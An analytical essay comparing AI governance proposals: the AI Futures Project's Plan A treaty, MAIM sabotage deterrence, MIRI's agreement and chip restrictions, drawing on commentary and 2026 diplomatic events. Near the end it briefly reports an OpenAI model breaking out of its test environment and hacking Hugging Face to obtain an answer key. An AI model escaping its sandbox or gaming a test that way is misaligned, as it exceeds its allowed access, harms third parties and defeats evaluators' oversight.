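In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. *Five counterintuitive insights* makes a similar point from the other side, arguing that even if alignment proves intractable, studying stronger systems could help bring about a more stable halt. Leaders would then have to stop after their economies had come to depend on AI.

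### Fewer chips instead of slower algorithms

Plan A lets the world's computing power grow while slowing the improvement of algorithms, on the grounds that inspectors can watch data centres, whereas ideas for better algorithms can leak. Extra computing power also lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods. For example, they could forbid AI systems from reasoning in a form that people can't read, and make up for the lost ability with more chips.

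Some LessWrong commenters would instead restrict chips and factories, which are at least physical objects that a government can find. One doubted that regulators could police algorithms. The commenter imagined an American agency trying to find out whether an Indian company had left something important out of a paper, when a quarter of the agency's 200 staff had joined because an offshore data centre was harming the fish.

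This commenter proposed that countries destroy many of their AI chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If the deal collapsed, they would need perhaps ten to twenty years to rebuild, which would give them time to negotiate another. A milder proposal in the same discussion would let algorithms improve but heavily restrict the supply of chips. Its proponent thought this might gain fifteen to thirty years.

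The AI Futures Project replied that destroying the supply chain was a version of Plan S and possibly better than Plan A. It worried mainly about a hidden stock of, say, 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage in Plan A, where everyone has plenty of computing power, but might be decisive in a world that had given most of it up. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project and that chips wear out after about five years. Neither side has shown how fast a country could rebuild, though the proposal depends on it.

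### What if the deal breaks down?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, makes a related argument in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The tinder is the computing power that accumulates while the deal lasts, along with the algorithms that companies have published but regulators have banned. If the deal collapses, whoever restarts the race can use both immediately.

In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the treaty collapsed in 2033, the explosion would then be 5² = 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, 5⁴ = 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

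More companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion. A government that feared someone else might secretly start one would be tempted to do it first, so the treaty would be more likely to collapse, and its collapse would be more dangerous.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But if the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of computing power would have prevented a rapid explosion, Plan A could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

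A rough calculation shows how sharp the contrast is. Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of collapsing, and the risk of extinction is 5% if it holds and *r* if it collapses. The total risk under Plan A is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × *r*.

If the risk without a deal is 99%, Plan A is safer whatever *r* is. If that risk is 10%, Plan A is safer only if *r* is below 15%. People who think the present course is fairly safe therefore have good reason to worry about dry tinder, but those who think it is nearly hopeless can mostly ignore it.

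### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's answer to this problem is mutually assured compute destruction, which would let the United States and China destroy or disable each other's compute if the deal failed. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States.

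*Five counterintuitive insights* explains that if the deal broke down, each country would ideally destroy its own data centres as it left, without any need for bombing. It could not defend them and would not want its rival to seize them. Both countries would then rely on a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", split between them in roughly the same proportions as computing power was before the deal.

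This arrangement would remove some of MAIM's weaknesses, because the two governments would agree on the rules and inspections in advance and deliberately leave their data centres exposed. Davidson still doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take several days to detect cheating, and a fast intelligence explosion could be over by then. The cheating government might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres.

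Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that prevents a nuclear first strike could also stop a government from punishing another for cheating. If China destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own, so it might prefer to join the race.

The cold storage makes this worse for China. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%, but their shares of the cold storage are 80% and 8%. If China punished an American violation, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. The governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. By then these would make up most of the physical economy, and Davidson thinks it unlikely that either government would destroy them. As one remedy, Davidson suggests letting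 highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, though no one could then stop an attack triggered by a false alarm.

Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms advance slowly. Governments could build more data centres later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to give up existing ones. However, algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson is not sure which approach is safer overall.

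In a comment under the launch post on LessWrong, Hendrycks objected instead that the scenario did not cite MAIM, which he called the more general version of the idea. He wrote that the omission would count as plagiarism in any other context, and that he had told the authors about it before publication. The AI Futures Project apologised for an oversight and promised to add a footnote.

Plan A was right to cite MAIM, since both schemes rely on each country being able to destroy its rival's AI capacity. But Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres far from cities, while Plan A's treaty would put each country's data centres near its rival's territory, so that the owner gives up hope of defending them.

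## Does MAIM legitimise a race, and are treaties politically out of reach?

Some LessWrong writers think that recommending threats of sabotage is harmful even if nobody carries them out. Critics of treaties object that no superpower would sign one.

### Does MAIM make sabotage look normal?

The LessWrong critic who called the strategy a path to doom granted that MAIM is probably the default, but objected that Hendrycks and his colleagues treat blackmail, cyberattacks and even physical attacks as normal while dismissing a peaceful moratorium as unviable. The critic called this state of affairs a hot war. Influential readers might then decide that diplomacy isn't worth trying. The critic wanted people as prominent as Hendrycks and his colleagues to campaign for a pause whenever experts put the risk of extinction above three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly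 applied to the first atomic test.

"Hot war" is the wrong name for most of the escalation ladder, since espionage and covert action were routine in the Cold War. But the writer is right that the paper treats MAIM and a moratorium unequally. It rejects a moratorium as unverifiable, then recommends inspections to stabilise MAIM, even though those inspections would also make a moratorium easier to verify.

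The March 2025 post that gave the winner of the race an infinite payoff makes a similar charge about nonproliferation. Its writer thinks talk of terrorists lets the great powers avoid the harder question of how to cooperate, especially since one country's terrorist may be another's deniable proxy. The post concludes that MAIM would lock countries into an arms race. It proposes instead a superintelligence that nobody controls, "collaboratively grown with human love", but this does not address the concern of people whose main fear is losing control of AI.

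Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM to deter a bid for monopoly, and Hendrycks opposes an American AI Manhattan Project. In an interview with the journalist Robert Wright, quoted in the "doom" post, Hendrycks denied that the paper was hawkish and said it practically made fun of attempts to take over the world with superintelligence. Wright suspected that the policies Hendrycks favours would crush a rival superpower anyway. The post's writer asked how the paper's opposition to a monopoly fits with keeping advanced chips from China. A more hopeful LessWrong commenter predicted that MAIM's threats would lead to "mutually assured cooperation".

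How much harm the paper does depends on what governments would have done without it. If spies and military hackers would target AI projects anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, publishing that prediction changes little. Recommending that states get better at it could change more. In a 2025 review, Mowshowitz thought all but one of the paper's listed technical tasks were obviously good ideas. The exception was preparing cyberattacks on AI data centres, which Mowshowitz presumed the American government was already doing in secret.

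The charge of legitimising a race also applies to Plan A. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to improve the plan before publication, thinks its story reinforces a harmful narrative about racing China. He would rather deny that it is a race, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Mowshowitz has always hated the race framing and spent years fighting it, but now thinks that planners have to acknowledge it, because people in Washington talk this way and a scenario in which the United States and China trusted each other would strike most readers as unrealistic. Kokotajlo gave much the same defence on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026, then added that Ngo might be right.

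### Would inspections make MAIM unnecessary?

In a comment on Mowshowitz's 2025 review, one reader tried to describe a stable version of MAIM. An international agency would inspect the whole supply chain, from the machines that print chips to the data centres that use them, and limit the size of training clusters. If a country refused inspection, the others would respond as they would to a missile launch, with an immediate nuclear attack. The commenter saw several problems with this, including that politicians might not want to end the world because a country had withdrawn from a treaty.

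Another commenter replied that if states could set up such an agency, they could probably coordinate well enough to do without MAIM. This is mostly right, because governments that accept limits on clusters and let inspectors check them have already agreed to a treaty. They would still have to decide how to respond to a violation, though, and MIRI's draft keeps military force as a last resort. The commenter also doesn't explain how states would reach that point. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would push them towards inspections, so the disagreement is about whether threats bring an agreement closer or damage the negotiations.

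### Lawful force and unilateral force

In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* to explain why he wants a treaty backed by force but opposes violence by individuals. He argues that lawful force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so they can predict and avoid it, as most people avoid prison by paying their taxes.

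Yudkowsky also argues that lawless violence would not stop superintelligence. If an attack ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed and carry on, so only a rule that applies everywhere would work. Much the same objection applies to a state that sabotages a single project while other companies and countries, including its own, continue.

MAIM partly meets Yudkowsky's standard. Few states could carry out the sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain the escalation ladder in advance. But the red line is vague and each government decides for itself where it lies, so a state can reliably avoid force only by giving up advanced AI altogether.

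A treaty doesn't automatically meet the standard either. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea builds an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips. The United States and China threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refuses, they strike, even though it has about fifty nuclear bombs. North Korea would know exactly what the rule was, though it never agreed to it. Yudkowsky thinks wars often start because someone misreads such a warning, and mentions the theory that Hitler mistook Britain's polite diplomatic language over Poland for weakness.

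One commenter agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that this distinction is the same as the one between states and everyone else, since states can be capricious too. The commenter argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because the king was violating norms that Parliament upheld, not because Parliament was part of the state. By that reasoning, bombing a rival's data centre isn't lawful merely because a government ordered it.

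### Would a superpower sign?

A commenter on MIRI's announcement asked what superpower would agree to "shooting itself in the foot" by permanently handing power to another body. The commenter pointed out that after the Second World War, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear weapons under United Nations control.

Someone on MIRI's team replied that the agreement assumes a world in which at least some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Countries that join would get chips to run existing AI models. Those that refuse would get no chips, or would risk member countries disrupting their AI projects, so refusing wouldn't be very attractive.

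This explains why a third country might join, but not why the United States and China would start the coalition, since neither has reason to expect that the other would cut off its chips and win. The commenter made this point in a second reply, arguing that if China proposed the deal, Americans could accuse it of trying to slow them down, and that even a worried president would have to persuade political and business allies to give up power. The case for the two founders taking part depends almost entirely on MIRI's assumption that their leaders are afraid.

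MIRI had already dealt with part of the objection. An earlier draft of its proposal would have created a strong central authority. The November 2025 version would leave most of the checking to the United States and China, with the international body in a coordinating role. The team also stopped calling the proposal a treaty.

Yudkowsky takes encouragement from nuclear nonproliferation. In the 1940s and 1950s some people thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb, and they were wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other countries from getting it, despite hating each other. However, they kept their own nuclear weapons, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would require the strongest countries to give up a technology they badly want.

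Some critics of Plan A think that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent, and that the United States would insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz concedes that if they are right, there is probably no deal that both countries would accept. The terms of Plan A give this objection some support. Although the plan rebalances the two countries' shares of computing power over time, Chinese negotiators would surely notice that if the deal collapsed, China would have only a tenth as many stored chips to fall back on as the United States.

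Mowshowitz answers "Not with that attitude" to the objections that America or China would never agree to a treaty, and says anyone who believes them should start working on an alternative. This is more encouragement than argument, but he also gives examples. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to order long lockdowns and hand out trillions in cash, and peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until the two sides signed. These examples show that politics can change quickly in a crisis, but not how often it does, because people remember the treaties that were signed better than those that weren't.

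Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests agreeing on triggers in advance. People who doubt that superintelligence is near could promise to take a slowdown seriously if, say, unemployment passed 25% or AI helped cause a terrible pandemic. Both sides would accept the deal because only those worried about superintelligence expect the triggers to be met. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have crossed many earlier red lines with almost no hesitation.

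Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, because even a partial or clumsy version would help. He thinks governments would make a lot of progress with the verification and strong transparency alone.

### Would ageing leaders gamble?

Arnold compared a shutdown with a controlled slowdown in a LessWrong post. One commenter doubted that governments would keep to a shutdown agreement even if they signed one. Most people in power are over fifty and will probably die of natural causes unless superintelligence transforms medicine first. Some experts put the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe at only about 20%. The commenter feared that many leaders would privately accept those odds for a chance at immortality and convince themselves they were acting out of patriotism. The commenter still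 supported a shutdown, despite expecting to die as a result.

Other people on the thread were less cynical. One pointed out that caring about somebody younger would be enough for a leader to refuse the gamble, even if they didn't care about the distant future. Another thought most people would reject even a 5% risk of destroying the world, because the idea horrifies them. Arnold's side doubted that governments were anywhere near making this calculation. Another objection was that many politicians would dismiss radical life extension as science fiction. The first commenter replied that anyone who believes superintelligence could kill them will probably believe it could save them.

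Someone also asked why this was a problem for a shutdown in particular, since leaders could cheat on a slowdown for the same reason. A rough calculation with invented figures suggests an answer. Suppose a completely selfish leader has 20 years left to live, and superintelligence would add 100 years if it went well.

- Racing now carries a 20% risk of death, so it is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 years on average.
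- A slowdown delays superintelligence by ten years and cuts the risk to 5%. If the leader has an 80% chance of surviving the decade, it is worth about 9 years of ordinary life plus 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, or 85 in total.
- A shutdown that outlasts the leader is worth 20.

Even this leader prefers the slowdown to the race, as long as it cuts the risk to below about 11% and the deal holds. A long shutdown is far worse for this leader than either. The argument about ageing leaders is therefore a reason to doubt that a shutdown would last, but it could even favour a slowdown.

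Arnold claims that a shutdown is only two or three steps beyond a fully implemented Plan A. Both plans begin with the same difficult political work of getting governments to locate their chips and let foreigners inspect them. Arnold thinks it would be odd to assume that countries could do all that but not the last few steps. He suspects that people compare a clumsy campaign for a shutdown with a skilful one for Plan A. A Plan A supporter thought a shutdown was probably a bit harder politically, but wasn't sure, because it might appeal more to people who dislike technology than Plan A, which automates much of the economy.

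Arnold is right that the early work is the same. But inspections don't make anyone want to stop AI, even though they make it possible, and the last steps would take away the growth, medicine and payments to citizens that Plan A offers in return for restraint.

### What governments did in 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a name that makes them sound closer to MIRI's agenda than they are. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on the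 new term, but the Chinese government's statement still uses "AI".

The Trump-Xi summit set no limits on AI development. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such communications could help stop a government from mistaking limited sabotage under MAIM for the start of a war, and could also help clear up suspected violations of a treaty.

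Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. In July, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key.

After that incident Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut that of Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30% to 20%. The remaining seven percentage points went to other outcomes, which may include a small American slowdown or an attempt to sabotage China. He had become more confident that the race would not simply continue, but only slightly more confident that a treaty would replace it.

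### Does Plan A's timetable survive?

In the AI Futures Project's story, the 2028 presidential candidates argue about AI, and the winner begins to carry out Plan A in 2029. Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, which was the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo already expected it sooner. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly.

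Kokotajlo's own forecast leaves the plan very little time. In July, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That implies about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before the new president takes office. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the step from there to superintelligence might take between a few months and a year, so a president who opened negotiations in January 2029 could easily be too late.

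The timetable is therefore tight at best, though governments could adopt the plan earlier. The current American administration would have to start it, and Trump has said he wants to leave regulation alone. Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's July interview, the initial verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

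Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for such rules in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. A domestic law wouldn't need China's agreement, and by slowing American companies it could allow time to negotiate. Kokotajlo expects it to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. If it didn't, the United States would have only about six months, his estimate of its lead, to reach a deal before China caught up.
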